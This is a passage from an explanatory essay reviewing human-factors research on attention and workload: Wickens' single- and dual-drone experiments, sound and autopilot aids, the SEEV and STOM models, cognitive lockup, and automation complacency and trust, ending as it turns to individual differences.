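Eight years before the Predator model appeared, Wickens and others at the University of Illinois measured how well one pilot could fly two simulated drones. The US Army planned to fly its drones with smaller crews, and there was a precedent in civil aviation. In the 1980s, Boeing had persuaded American regulators that automation would let two people fly large jets that had needed three.

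The researchers tried two ways of making the job easier, presenting some of the information as sound and automating the steering. Multiple Resource Theory predicts that sound will help because it moves work from a busy sense to an idle one. Any theory of attention would predict that automation helps, because it removes work altogether.

### A single drone

Wickens and Dixon (2002), in *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, began with one drone. Eighteen student pilots each flew three missions of 50 to 70 minutes. Each mission had ten legs, and on every leg the pilots had to fly to a building at given coordinates and answer a question about the tanks and helicopters around it. On the way, they searched the camera image for a camouflaged bunker. They also watched four gauges for a needle drifting into the red, which meant a system had failed.

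When she found the building or the bunker, she put the drone into a circling pattern, zoomed in and described what she saw, often using compass directions. The camera image, the map, the gauges and her instructions appeared in four windows on one screen. The windows were 7 to 23.5 degrees of visual angle apart, too far for her to read two at once.

Each pilot flew one mission in each of three conditions. In the baseline condition, she steered with a joystick and read everything from the screen. In the auditory condition, the computer read her instructions aloud and sounded an alarm when a gauge entered the red. In the automation condition, she typed in the coordinates and an autopilot flew the drone there, but she still had to read the instructions and watch the gauges.

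With the alarm, pilots noticed more failures and dealt with them faster when the failures came while they were setting a course or flying normally. The alarm made no significant difference when the failure came about five seconds after they had begun inspecting a building or bunker. Competition for the eyes cannot explain this, because their ears were as free during an inspection as at any other time. Wickens and Dixon attributed the result to the thinking that the inspection required, since the pilot had to keep a target in view from a circling aircraft while working out which way was north.

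This fits Wickens' theory, in which perception and thought share a resource whichever sense the information came through. But the other theories can explain it just as well, because an alarm would also fail to help if the pilot does one demanding task at a time, or if she has a single supply of effort and the inspection uses nearly all of it.

The completion times suggest that pilots worked on one task at a time. When a failure occurred while they were inspecting a bunker, they took at least as long to finish both tasks as the sum of the times for each alone. With the alarm or the autopilot, they took five or six seconds longer than the sum, though neither difference was statistically significant. Wickens and Dixon call this cognitive tunneling, which means concentrating on one task for so long that you neglect the others.

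Sound also helped the pilots find bunkers, but only when a gauge had just failed. In the baseline condition, they found about half the bunkers when nothing else had just happened, but only 17% when a gauge had failed just before the bunker came into view. With the alarm, they dealt with the failure five or six seconds sooner and returned to the camera image in time to see the bunker. When no failure came first, sound did not significantly improve their search, even though they no longer had to keep glancing at the gauges.

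The autopilot helped the search more. Pilots found 90% of the bunkers with it. Without it, they strayed so far from the route that 28% of the bunkers never appeared in the camera image, and they found only 66% of the rest. With the autopilot, they also noticed more failures while setting a course and during normal flight, but they did not respond any faster.

### What each theory predicted for a second drone

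In their 2003 study, Wickens and colleagues gave each pilot a second drone, with its own screen, joystick and keypad. The two screens were more than 30 degrees apart, so pilots usually had to turn their heads to look from one to the other. Each pilot flew in only one of the three conditions, completing one mission with one drone and another with two.

The study almost certainly had 36 pilots, although the report's abstract gives the number as 24. The methods section describes 34 men and 2 women, and the statistical tests fit three groups of twelve.

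The researchers also offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the two best pilots in each group of six, hoping that those who tried harder would overcome the tunneling.

The researchers worked out beforehand what each theory implied for the step from one drone to two. Under strict single-channel theory, a second drone doubles the time the tasks take, so it should double every loss in performance. If flying one drone without an autopilot lowers the share of bunkers that pilots find by 20 percentage points, flying two without one should lower it by 40.

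Kahneman's version of single-resource theory also predicts that losses grow, though not that they exactly double. Because the supply of effort falls further behind demand as the load rises, any extra difficulty should reduce performance substantially more with two drones than with one.

Multiple Resource Theory makes neither prediction. It implies that spoken instructions and audible alarms should reduce interference with the visual tasks, however many drones the pilot controls. It doesn't specify how much worse she should do with two drones than with one.

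### The results

The pilots found fewer bunkers with two drones in every condition, by 13 to 17 percentage points:

| | One drone, baseline | One drone, sound | One drone, autopilot | Two drones, baseline | Two drones, sound | Two drones, autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57% | 45% | 92% | 40% | 28% | 79% |
| Failures detected | 85% | 92% | 93% | 73% | 98% | 83% |
| Time to detect a failure | 7.2 s | 3.6 s | 8.3 s | 10.9 s | 3.9 s | 11.2 s |
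| Time to report on a building | 28.8 s | 21.9 s | 21.2 s | 29.1 s | 26.9 s | 25.6 s |
| Correct reports on buildings | 86% | 86% | 89% | 92% | 78% | 88% |

Adding a second drone hardly affected the main mission. Neither the time nor the accuracy of the reports on buildings changed significantly. Pilots who steered by hand strayed about 2.8 kilometres from the route on average, whether they had one drone or two. Wickens and colleagues think the pilots treated these tasks as the most important and protected them. Steering was also easy to protect, because a drone flew straight on if left alone.

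These figures do not fit the prediction that losses double. Flying without the autopilot lowered the share of bunkers the pilots found by 35 percentage points when they had one drone and by 39 when they had two. It lowered the share of failures they detected by 8 points with one drone and by 10 with two.

### Gains from another sense and gains from less work

Sound helped most with detecting failures. Without an audible alarm, pilots took 3 to 4 seconds longer to detect a failure when they had a second drone. With the alarm, the delay was only 0.3 seconds and not statistically significant. Pilots with the alarm missed almost no failures, even when they controlled two drones.

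The use of another sense may not explain all of this benefit, because the alarm also did part of the pilot's work. In the other two conditions, she had to look at eight moving needles and judge whether one had crossed into the red. In the auditory condition, the computer detected the crossing and sounded an alarm when she needed to act. Measuring the benefit of hearing alone would have required a group with a visual alarm, such as a flashing gauge.

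The spoken instructions are a fairer test because they gave pilots the same information through a different sense. The screen showed the instructions for 15 seconds, while the spoken version lasted 7 to 9 seconds. Pilots in every condition could press a button to repeat them. Those who heard the instructions asked for repeats less often than the baseline group, by 39% with one drone and 25% with two.

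Wickens and colleagues explain that pilots who had to read the instructions understood them less well because they kept looking away to check the other windows. Hearing the instructions helped, but much of the benefit may come from having one fewer place to look. As with other widely spaced displays, the result does not show that the mind has separate resources for hearing and sight. In 2002, Wickens and Dixon had suggested another possible reason for the benefit, that people may remember verbal information longer when they hear it.

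The pilots with sound found fewer bunkers than those without it, 45% against 57% with one drone and 28% against 40% with two. If sound frees visual resources, they should also have found more. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that sound did not impair the visual tasks. But with only twelve pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real impairment of the kind that auditory preemption would produce.

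The autopilot's benefits spread further. For the bunkers, we can split the gain into two parts by using the researchers' figures for the bunkers that came into view:

| | One drone | Two drones |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the baseline condition | 57% | 40% |
| Found in the baseline condition, counting only bunkers in view | 76% | 52% |
| Found with the autopilot, which brought every bunker into view | 92% | 79% |

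With one drone, about 19 percentage points of the gain came from flying the right route and 16 from having less to do. With two drones, those figures were about 12 and 27 points. The gain from the route depends on the experiment's design, because the researchers placed every bunker on the straight line that the autopilot followed, and real targets will not always lie on that line.

The other part grew from 16 points to 27. This fits Kahneman's account, which implies that relief from steering helps a pilot more when the pilot is already busier. The researchers tested the gain separately for one drone and for two, but did not report testing whether it was larger with two. They found that most other losses did not grow substantially.

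Pilots with the autopilot also asked for their instructions about half as often as the baseline group. Unlike for the pilots who heard the instructions, most of the reduction came in the middle of a leg, because the autopilot already had the coordinates and the pilots did not need to check where they were going. They still asked for the question about the building just before they arrived.

But the autopilot did not help pilots notice failures any faster. Those who used it still had to look at the gauges, and the second drone added four more. Sound and automation therefore solved different problems in this experiment. A control station could provide both, but no group had both, so the results do not show whether the benefits would add up.

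### Did the pilots work in parallel?

When pilots had two screens, a task on one often began before they had finished a task on the other. Wickens and colleagues compared the time pilots took to finish both tasks with the sum of their usual times for each. On average, the overlapping tasks took longer than the sum, so pilots would have been quicker if they had finished one before starting the other. The researchers attribute the extra time to switching back and forth, a delay that even strict single-channel theory does not include.

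The loss was significantly greater in the baseline condition than with sound or the autopilot. When an alarm sounded on one screen while pilots were inspecting a target on the other, they finished both tasks in less than the sum of their usual times, so they must have done some of the work in parallel. In the baseline condition, the two tasks took two to three times as long as they would have if done perfectly in parallel. The tasks overlapped too rarely for a statistical test.

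Pilots with the autopilot also seem to have done some work in parallel. When a pilot had an inspection on one screen and a failure on the other, she had three tasks in the baseline condition, where she was also steering, and two with the autopilot, which steered for her. Liao and Moray had found something similar in 1993. Their single-channel model predicted most measures of performance fairly well when people did four tasks at once, but people did better than it predicted when they had only two.

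If the pilots had finished each task before starting the next, they should also have responded more slowly to the second task the sooner it arrived, as people do in experiments on the refractory period. The researchers found no such relation. The correlation between the gap between tasks and the response time was 0.13, but the theory required a strong negative correlation.

So the pilots switched between tasks before finishing them. The researchers suggest that the pilots moved their attention between the screens about every three seconds, because adding the second drone delayed the detection of a visual failure by about three seconds. The researchers inferred this from response times, and recording the pilots' eye movements would test it more directly.

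Pilots finished the first task faster when the second one arrived soon after it, with a correlation of 0.68 between the gap and the time taken. The researchers thought that the pilots had sped up because they saw more work coming, but there would be a positive correlation even if no pilot ever sped up. This is because the analysis included only tasks that overlapped, and a second task that arrives late can overlap with the first only if the first takes a long time.

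#### Did the prizes stop the tunneling?

In 2003, unlike in 2002, the alarm helped pilots notice failures even while they were inspecting a target. Wickens and colleagues attribute the difference to the prizes. In their view, the earlier pilots could have dealt with an alarm during an inspection but chose not to, and the prospect of winning $10 made pilots willing to do so.

If so, tunneling is part of a person's allocation policy, and training or incentives could reduce it. But the researchers compared two experiments that differed in other ways besides whether pilots could win a prize. In the 2002 experiment, each pilot flew in all three conditions, and the researchers timed only the whole response to a failure. In the 2003 experiment, they timed detection and correction separately.

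They also present the result as support for Kahneman's idea that people can mobilise more effort. The prizes may well have worked, but his theory doesn't easily explain why, since bigger rewards had little effect in his own experiment.

### How well did the calculations predict the results?

The researchers made numerical predictions from two of the theories. For single-resource theory, they rated each activity from 0 to 2 on perception, thought and response, averaged the three ratings, and added the averages for all the activities the pilot had to do at once. In normal flight with one drone, steering scored 1.0, searching the camera image 0.7 and watching the gauges 0.3, for a total of 2.0.

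They then compared these totals with performance in the six combinations of condition and number of drones:

| Measure | Correlation with predicted demand |
|---|---|
| Requests to repeat instructions | 0.96 |
| Bunkers found | 0.93 |
| Failures detected | 0.49 |
| Time to detect a failure | 0.18 |

A simple sum of demands therefore predicted two of the measures very well. However, three of the six points came from missions with one drone and three from missions with two, so any calculation that rates two drones as harder than one will fit much of this pattern.

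The sum of the tasks' demands did not predict how well pilots detected failures. Both measures of detection depended heavily on whether the pilot saw the failure or heard an alarm, which should make no difference if all tasks share one pool of resources. The researchers had even given sound a small advantage in their ratings by halving the perceptual demand of listening to instructions, because a pilot can look at the map while she listens. That reasoning comes from Multiple Resource Theory, so the test favored the single-pool model.

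For Multiple Resource Theory, the researchers used IMPRINT, the Army's mission simulator, with conflict values that Wickens had published. They did not adjust the values to fit the results. They calculated the interference in nine situations, such as inspecting a bunker while correcting a failure.

IMPRINT predicted that sound would reduce interference by 10% to 25% in all nine situations. With sound, pilots detected more failures and asked for fewer repeats, and Wickens and colleagues considered most of these improvements similar in size to the predictions. Pilots also detected failures more than twice as fast, although the predicted interference was only about 10% lower. The researchers suggest that a small reduction in interference may be enough to end tunneling, after which a pilot can respond at once. They offered this explanation after seeing the result, and IMPRINT doesn't include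 a threshold below which tunneling ends.

The simulation also predicted that the autopilot would halve the interference between steering and searching. When pilots controlled two drones, they found almost twice as many bunkers with the autopilot as without it. The prediction and the result match only loosely, because an interference score does not convert into a number of bunkers, and part of the gain came from flying the right route.

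Two other predictions were wrong. Pilots did not find more bunkers with sound, and they did not detect failures faster with the autopilot. The researchers attribute the first result to the pilots' priorities. Sound may have freed some resources, but the pilots could use them for any task, and IMPRINT cannot predict which one they will choose. For the second, the researchers suggest that steering was so easy that removing it made little difference, and that lower demand ratings for steering would correct the prediction.

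None of the nine situations combined a task on one drone with a task on the other. The simulation therefore tested how well the theory ranks interfaces for a pilot's tasks within one drone's mission, but not whether it can predict how much the pilot's performance drops when a drone is added.

### A qualified yes

Wickens and colleagues concluded that each theory explained part of the data. Single-channel theory explained why pilots lost time between the screens, once the researchers added a penalty for switching. Single-resource theory explained how many bunkers the pilots found. The researchers needed Multiple Resource Theory to explain the difference between seeing and hearing. They argued that a useful model would have to include how much each task demands, which resources it shares with other tasks, and what pilots do first when they cannot do everything at once.

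The researchers gave "only a very qualified 'yes'" to the question of whether one person can control two drones. Pilots completed the basic mission with two drones but missed many more bunkers than with one. An army using drones for reconnaissance may care about those bunkers as much as about the planned targets.

The experiment also showed the aids at their best, because the automation was essentially perfect. The researchers expected substantial problems with two drones if the automation were imperfect. A pilot who has to check whether the autopilot is on course still does some of the visual work that the autopilot was supposed to remove.

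### Listening to a drone's course

The Illinois pilots still steered in most conditions. Donmez, Cummings and Graham studied a job closer to pure supervision in *Auditory Decision Aiding in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. In their simulation, drones followed planned routes to a series of targets. The supervisor launched the weapons, corrected drones that drifted off course and decided what to do when one was running late for a target. The supervisor also listened to radio chatter and clicked a button whenever the word "push" was spoken.

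The researchers wanted to know whether a continuous sound would help the supervisor more than an ordinary beep. Turning data into sound is called sonification. Hospital monitors use it when their beeps follow a patient's heartbeat and drop in pitch as the blood carries less oxygen. The sound for a drone's course resembled the wind in an open car and grew more intense as the drone drifted further off course. The sound for its schedule resembled an organ chord and changed when the drone fell behind.

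Thirty-nine members of the US military each supervised one drone in one session and four in another. Some heard a continuous sound for both problems, some heard beeps for both, and the rest heard one of each.

People corrected a drone's course 1.9 seconds faster with the continuous sound than with the beep, a 19% improvement. The benefit was about the same with one drone and with four. Donmez and colleagues suggest that the sound let people hear a drift developing and anticipate where the drone would go. The sound for late arrivals had no such benefit, perhaps because it changed only when a drone was already late.

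The beep was a weak basis for comparison. It played once, for about eight milliseconds. The researchers had modelled it on the alerts in the Army's Shadow control stations, but two-thirds of the people who heard beeps said the sounds were hard to tell from the background noise. A longer beep might have narrowed the gap.

The continuous course sound also made people slower to deal with late arrivals when they had four drones. They did worst when the late arrival was signalled by a beep while the course sound was playing. Multiple Resource Theory predicts that two things a person has to listen to will interfere with each other. But the course sound may have drowned out the beep, so that people had trouble hearing it rather than attending to both sounds.

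That could explain why the number of drones mattered. With four drones, the sound followed whichever was furthest off course, so it was probably louder more of the time. The supervisor also had to look at the map to see which drone had drifted, because the sound was the same for all of them. Donmez and colleagues think this need to divide attention among the drones may explain part of the slowdown.

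The study cannot show how much people gained from hearing a problem instead of seeing it, because every group heard some kind of alert and could see the same information on the screen.

However, it separates the number of drones from the amount of work. The researchers gave people eight problems in each session, whether one drone had all of them or four drones shared them. With four drones, people took only about 0.9 seconds longer to correct a course, a difference that was not quite statistically significant, and they did not report a higher workload. In the Illinois study, the second drone came with its own buildings, bunkers and gauges. Some of the difficulty of adding a drone may therefore come from the extra work it brings rather than from having another drone to watch.

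Because sounds can mask each other, the same group also tried touch. In *Assessing the Impact of Haptic Peripheral Displays for UAV Operators*, Donmez, Graham and Cummings (2008) gave supervisors of four drones a vibrating wristband for course deviations and an inflatable vest for late arrivals. People corrected courses faster when the wristband's vibration was continuous and grew stronger as a drone drifted. For late arrivals, a two-second squeeze from the vest worked better than one that lasted until they responded.

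This result agrees with the earlier finding that a continuous signal suits a problem that develops gradually. But the study was a pilot with 13 participants, most from the researchers' own laboratory, and it did not compare touch with sound.

### Speaking to the vehicles

In all these experiments, the aids changed how information reached the person. Multiple Resource Theory also predicts a benefit from changing how the person responds, for instance by speaking a command instead of entering it by hand. *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles* (2011) reports two experiments on this question. Novices checked targets using the sensors of one, two, three or five simulated vehicles, which they controlled with either a gamepad alone or a gamepad and speech. They also had to respond to warnings.

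People who could use both speech and the gamepad responded better to warnings. The theory predicts this if spoken commands leave more manual resources for other tasks. But these people also used fewer commands to move the sensors and classify the targets, so speech may have helped partly by reducing the work. The result does not show how much of the gain came from using a different resource.

People performed best with one vehicle and about equally well with two, three or five. Their workload ratings rose most between one vehicle and three. People with poor spatial ability responded more slowly to warnings when they controlled five, which an average over the whole group could hide.

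Although performance stayed level from two vehicles to five, people using the gamepad tended to issue fewer commands as the number of vehicles grew. They were issuing fewer commands while controlling more sensors, so each vehicle must have received much less of their attention.

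## What does an overloaded supervisor neglect?

Multiple Resource Theory helps explain why people supervising several vehicles could not attend to all of them, but it does not predict which vehicle or task they would neglect. Wickens attributes that to a person's allocation policy, and the workload tools do not predict it either. He and others have therefore built separate models of where people look and which task they choose.

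### Where people look

The SEEV (salience, effort, expectancy, value) model predicts how a person divides her glances among several displays. Salience is how conspicuous a display is, so a flashing light is more salient than a steady one. Effort is how much work it takes to look at the display. Wickens and colleagues cite a 1970 scheme by Sanders, in which a person sees anything within 2 degrees of her gaze without moving her eyes, moves her eyes for anything up to 30 degrees away, and turns her head beyond that. Expectancy is how likely she thinks a display is to show something new. Value is the importance of her task multiplied by the display's relevance to it.

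One common version of the model adds the four together:

attractiveness = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

The capital letters are ratings of the display, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each influence affects the person. The chance that she looks at a display next is proportional to its attractiveness. The model repeats this calculation about three times a second, which is as often as the eyes can move to a new place (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015, *Discrete task switching in overload*).

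In an invented example, a supervisor is looking at a drone's camera image, with a map nearby and a row of gauges further away. All the weights are 1:

| Display | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attractiveness | Chance of the next glance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera image | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| Map | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| Gauges | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 20% |

If the supervisor considered only expectancy and value, the gauges would get 31% of her glances. She neglects them because they are hard to reach. Moving them beside the camera image would cut the effort to 0 and raise their share to 33%. A flashing gauge with a salience of 3 would raise it to 38%, even if the gauges stayed where they are.

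Other versions of the model multiply expectancy by value, as Carbonell did in a 1966 forerunner. The difference matters for rare failures. If the supervisor is certain that a gauge will never leave its normal range, its expectancy is 0. Multiplying then gives her no reason to check it, however serious a failure would be, whereas with addition she still glances at it sometimes because of the value term.

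People's glances follow these influences fairly well. Senders found in 1964 that people divided their attention among displays in proportion to how fast each one changed. In three flight-simulator experiments that Wickens and others reported in 2003, the model closely predicted the share of time that experienced pilots spent looking at each part of the cockpit. Skilled pilots divide their glances better than less skilled ones, and experienced operating-theatre nurses show the same advantage.

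A person can look at a display without noticing what has changed on it. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) therefore extended the SEEV model to predict noticing, and compared it with 25 studies of pilots who missed unexpected events that mattered for safety. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe a later version of MIDAS, the cockpit-design software, in which SEEV guides the simulated operator's gaze.

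### Which task people choose

The Strategic Task Overload Management (STOM) model applies the same idea to whole tasks. It describes a person who has several tasks to do but can do only one at a time. At each step, she either continues her current task or switches to a waiting one. She is more likely to switch to a waiting task if it is easy, important, interesting or conspicuous. She is also more reluctant to leave her current task if it is interesting or important.

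Wickens and colleagues combined 31 experiments to estimate how strong these tendencies are. They are most confident about people's reluctance to switch. They concluded from 25 estimates that people stay with their current task about 60% of the time. Eleven experiments compared easier tasks with harder ones, and people chose the easier one 63% of the time on average. If only these two tendencies mattered, a supervisor with one easy and one hard task waiting would have about a 60% chance of continuing her current task, a 25% chance of switching to the easy one, and a 15% chance of switching to the hard one.

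The 60% figure comes mostly from experiments that were little like supervision. Researchers told people to do two tasks equally often and in random order, which would have meant switching on half of their choices. People actually switched on 28% to 48% of them, depending on the experiment. Wickens and colleagues admit that many of the studies did not truly overload anyone.

The time scale is a problem too. They suggest one decision about every 0.7 seconds, the shortest time that pilots spent on any task in an earlier simulator study. At that rate, a person with a 60% chance of staying at each decision leaves a task after 1.75 seconds on average and stays for ten seconds less than one time in a thousand. The basic reluctance to switch therefore cannot explain why pilots or plant operators sometimes concentrate on one problem for minutes. Either other features of the task make them much more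 likely to stay, or they decide whether to switch much less often.

Evidence about the other features was thin in 2015:

| Feature of the waiting task | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Importance | Three studies, with mixed results |
| Interest | One direct study, in which people preferred interesting search databases to easier ones |
| Conspicuousness | People switched to sounds more readily than to visual signals, by about 12%; in intensive care, a visual reminder gave a task a 28% advantage over having no reminder |

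The most worrying result for a supervisor is that a task's importance has only a weak effect on which task people choose. In a 1994 flight-simulator study by Raby and Wickens, importance affected how long pilots stayed with a task, but not necessarily whether they turned to it. Gutzwiller, Wickens and Clegg, in *Workload overload modeling*, let people switch freely among four tasks and found that importance had only a small influence on their choices. Zabala, who recorded people's eye movements for a thesis, also suggests that importance affects how long people spend on a task more than whether they choose it.

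In Gutzwiller's doctoral experiments, people also chose an easy, conspicuous task over one they rated as more interesting and more important. A supervisor might therefore answer a flashing chat message while a drone with a difficult navigation fault drifts off course. Moving the chat to a headset might make her neglect the drone even more, because of auditory preemption.

The model has changed since then. In 2015, Wickens and colleagues assumed that the difficulty of the current task does not affect whether people leave it. In *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* (2016), Wickens, Gutzwiller and colleagues set out to test a version in which people avoid starting a difficult task but are less likely to leave it once they have begun, which could better explain long fixations. In *The Status of the Strategic Task Overload Model (STOM)* (2017), Wickens and Gutzwiller judged that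 the accumulating studies supported using the model to predict task choice, but had also uncovered uncertainties that needed more research.

Wickens and colleagues think people avoid switching tasks because switching takes mental effort. They point to bilingual speakers who were free to switch languages. Fluent bilinguals switched 35% of the time, while people whose English was much stronger than their Spanish switched only 24% of the time, perhaps because speaking already took more of their effort. A shortage of resources could therefore explain why an overloaded person rarely switches tasks, but not why she prefers an interesting task to an important one.

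### Fixed on the first fault

In 1972, the crew of an L-1011 airliner focused so intently on a possible landing-gear fault that they stopped monitoring their altitude and crashed into the Everglades. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant were so busy diagnosing a fault that they missed a critical indicator. Researchers call this kind of cognitive tunneling on a single fault "cognitive lockup."

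In a laboratory experiment by Moray and Rotenberg (1986), people supervised four simulated systems through which heated water flowed. When a blockage in an outflow pipe reduced the flow in one system, they had to detect and deal with the fault. In one trial, a second system failed 75 seconds after the first. People took much longer to detect the second fault than the first. Moray and Rotenberg concluded that people tend to deal with problems one after another rather than switch between them.

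Multiple Resource Theory predicts some of this delay, because diagnosing a fault and watching for another both take resources for perceiving and thinking, and both tasks in this experiment were visual. But the theory would be equally consistent with people continuing to watch all four systems and taking longer to repair the first, because which task suffers depends on their allocation policy.

Participants in Kerstholt and others (1996) also supervised four systems, but they could temporarily stabilise a faulty one while they attended to another. Most did not use this option, and tried to finish the first repair before starting the second. This is better evidence that people choose to work serially, since stabilising the first system would have freed resources for the second. Some participants did use the best strategy, so lockup is not inevitable. The drone pilots who dealt with alarms during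 an inspection when prizes were on offer may have overcome the same habit.

A person can also switch tasks at the wrong moment. *Applied Attention Theory*, a book by Wickens and Jason McCarley, describes a 1987 crash in Detroit that killed more than 100 people. The pilots broke off their preparations for take-off to answer a request from air traffic control. When they returned to their checklist, they missed the step of setting the flaps, which help the wing lift the aircraft at low speed.

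Resource conflict seems to influence how disruptive an interruption is. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening in a changing system. They began with 44 new graduates in air traffic management, who guided simulated aircraft to land. Half of them took a phone call of about 15 seconds mid-task. Afterwards, these graduates rated their awareness at 73 on average, compared with 86 for the others.

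In a second experiment, with 80 graduates, the researchers varied whether people saw or heard the main task and the interruption. Interruptions lowered awareness more when they used the same sense as the main task, as Multiple Resource Theory predicts. Visual interruptions were also more harmful than auditory ones.

These scores came from the graduates' own ratings, and the researchers calculated them as

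awareness = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

If an interruption makes the work feel 10 points more demanding and changes nothing else, the score falls by 10, even though the person understands the situation as well as before. Part of the result may therefore reflect workload rather than understanding. To separate the two, researchers could ask people where each aircraft is and where it is heading.

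### Automation that is usually right

A supervisor may also neglect automation because it has worked well so far. Researchers call it complacency when she checks the automation too little and misses its failures. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

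In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures efficiently with either kind of automation.

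Resource conflict explains why the other tasks mattered, but it cannot explain the difference between constant and changing reliability, because both groups did the same tasks with the same visual and manual demands. The people whose automation changed in reliability probably trusted it less and checked it more often. In SEEV terms, they had a higher expectancy of finding a failure.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A supervisor who checks every display exactly as often as she should will still miss some failures, because she is looking elsewhere when they happen. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that she checked the automation less often than an ideal observer would. This is a strong objection to experiments that count only missed failures. Training a supervisor to be less trusting will not help if she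 already divides her glances well, so a designer should instead give her an alarm or fewer things to watch.

In August 2026, allAfrica's *Air Traffic Control Is Becoming More Automated. Is Regulation Keeping Up?* described a doctoral study of automation in South African air traffic control. The study's survey of controllers pointed to complacency, over-reliance and fading manual skills, and to more work when automation failed. The controllers said they did not trust AI to do their job, but none knew how their own operations already used it. Distrust of automation in general evidently does not guarantee that people will check the particular systems they use.

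### When an aid is worse than none

The automation in the Illinois drone experiments was almost perfect, but real alarms and detection systems make mistakes. In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies of aids that diagnose a situation and are sometimes wrong. They estimated that people did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%. Reliability affected performance more when people had another task, which suggests that they depend on an aid more when they are busy.

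To find out that an automated aid is wrong, a supervisor has to check the raw information herself, and she has the least attention to spare for this when her other tasks are demanding. She could in principle ignore a bad aid and do no worse than she did without it, but she first has to notice that it is bad. Resource conflict can therefore explain why she relies on the aid. Whether she relies on it too much depends on how well her trust matches its reliability.

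The figure of 70% is an average over different tasks, and a single percentage doesn't show how many errors are misses and how many are false alarms. Phillips and Madhavan's *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust* describes a luggage-screening experiment in which a fifth of the bags contained a knife and the aid was right 70% of the time. If the aid was equally accurate for bags with and without knives, then for every 100 bags it would detect 14 of the 20 knives and raise 24 false alarms, so most of its 38 alarms would be wrong. A screener who passed every bag without looking would be right 80% of the time but would miss every knife. Whether the aid is worth having depends on how rare knives are, how much harm each kind of error does and how many knives people find unaided.

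Phillips and Madhavan wanted to know whether a second task changes how people use such an aid. Eighty-one students searched X-ray images while the aid gave its verdict as text. In one half of the session, they also counted a particular word or symbol in a text, or a particular word or sound in some music. The researchers expected the most interference from second tasks that shared both a sense and a code with the search or with the aid's messages. They measured trust with a questionnaire:

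| Second task | Trust without it | Trust with it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting a symbol in text | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Counting a word in text | 47.0 | 49.9 |
| Counting a sound in music | 46.2 | 50.6 |
| Counting a word in music | 63.5 | 59.8 |

Trust fell when the second task was counting symbols, which is visual and spatial like the search, and rose when it was counting written words, which is visual and verbal like the aid's messages. Phillips and Madhavan suggest that some second tasks were challenging enough to prevent complacency, while others disrupted the search and left people complacent. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and they don't report how many knives people found, so readers can't check which tasks disrupted the search. The average changes in trust were also only 3 to 5 points. At most, the experiment suggests that the kind of second task can influence trust,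 and Multiple Resource Theory has no rule for predicting whether interference will raise or lower it.

### Less routine work, harder failures

Better automation reduces the number of failures but can make each one harder to handle. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that an operator usually has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but automation has given them less practice, and taking over adds work.

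The degree of automation is how much of a job the automation does. It rises as the automation moves from gathering information to analysing it, recommending a decision and acting, and as it does more of the work at each stage. Onnasch and others (2014) combined 18 experiments and found that with a higher degree of automation, people had a lower workload and did better in routine conditions, but understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. These drawbacks seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions.

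Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this with 204 students, who had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other in a simulated air traffic control task. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs were in danger. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher. Both systems handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six.

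Students with the simpler automation resolved the missed conflicts faster, which fits the lumberjack effect. A student who is already judging pairs of aircraft has less to work out when a highlight is missing.

The students also rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement every three minutes. They resolved fewer missed conflicts after periods when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, but more when their trust was above their own average, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of complacency predicts. In an earlier experiment with the more capable automation, *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2022) found that students reacted more slowly after their trust rose. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because one is about how many conflicts the students resolved and the other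 is about how quickly they reacted. But they make it risky to build a system that takes work from people or returns it based on how much they say they trust the system.

The lumberjack effect is in dispute. Griffiths and colleagues note that some studies have found exceptions. Jamieson and Skraaning tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. They doubted that results from simpler laboratory tasks apply to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and others replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. Most of the evidence for the effect comes from volunteers in simplified simulations, so it is unclear how far it applies to professional operators, who have years of training and colleagues in the room.

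Resource conflict explains only part of this trade-off. Automation lowers the operator's workload by removing tasks, and a failure brings several back at once, so they interfere with each other. But the operator loses awareness before the failure, while she has resources to spare. She doesn't monitor the system best when it leaves her the least to do, as she would if a shortage of resources were the whole explanation. Researchers also have to consider whether she expects a failure, how engaged she is and whether she still practises the task.

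### Differences between supervisors

People may differ widely around these averages. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust*, a study of simulated air traffic control published in *Human Factors* on 11 March 2026, examined whether multitasking ability changes what people gain and lose by supervising imperfect automation.

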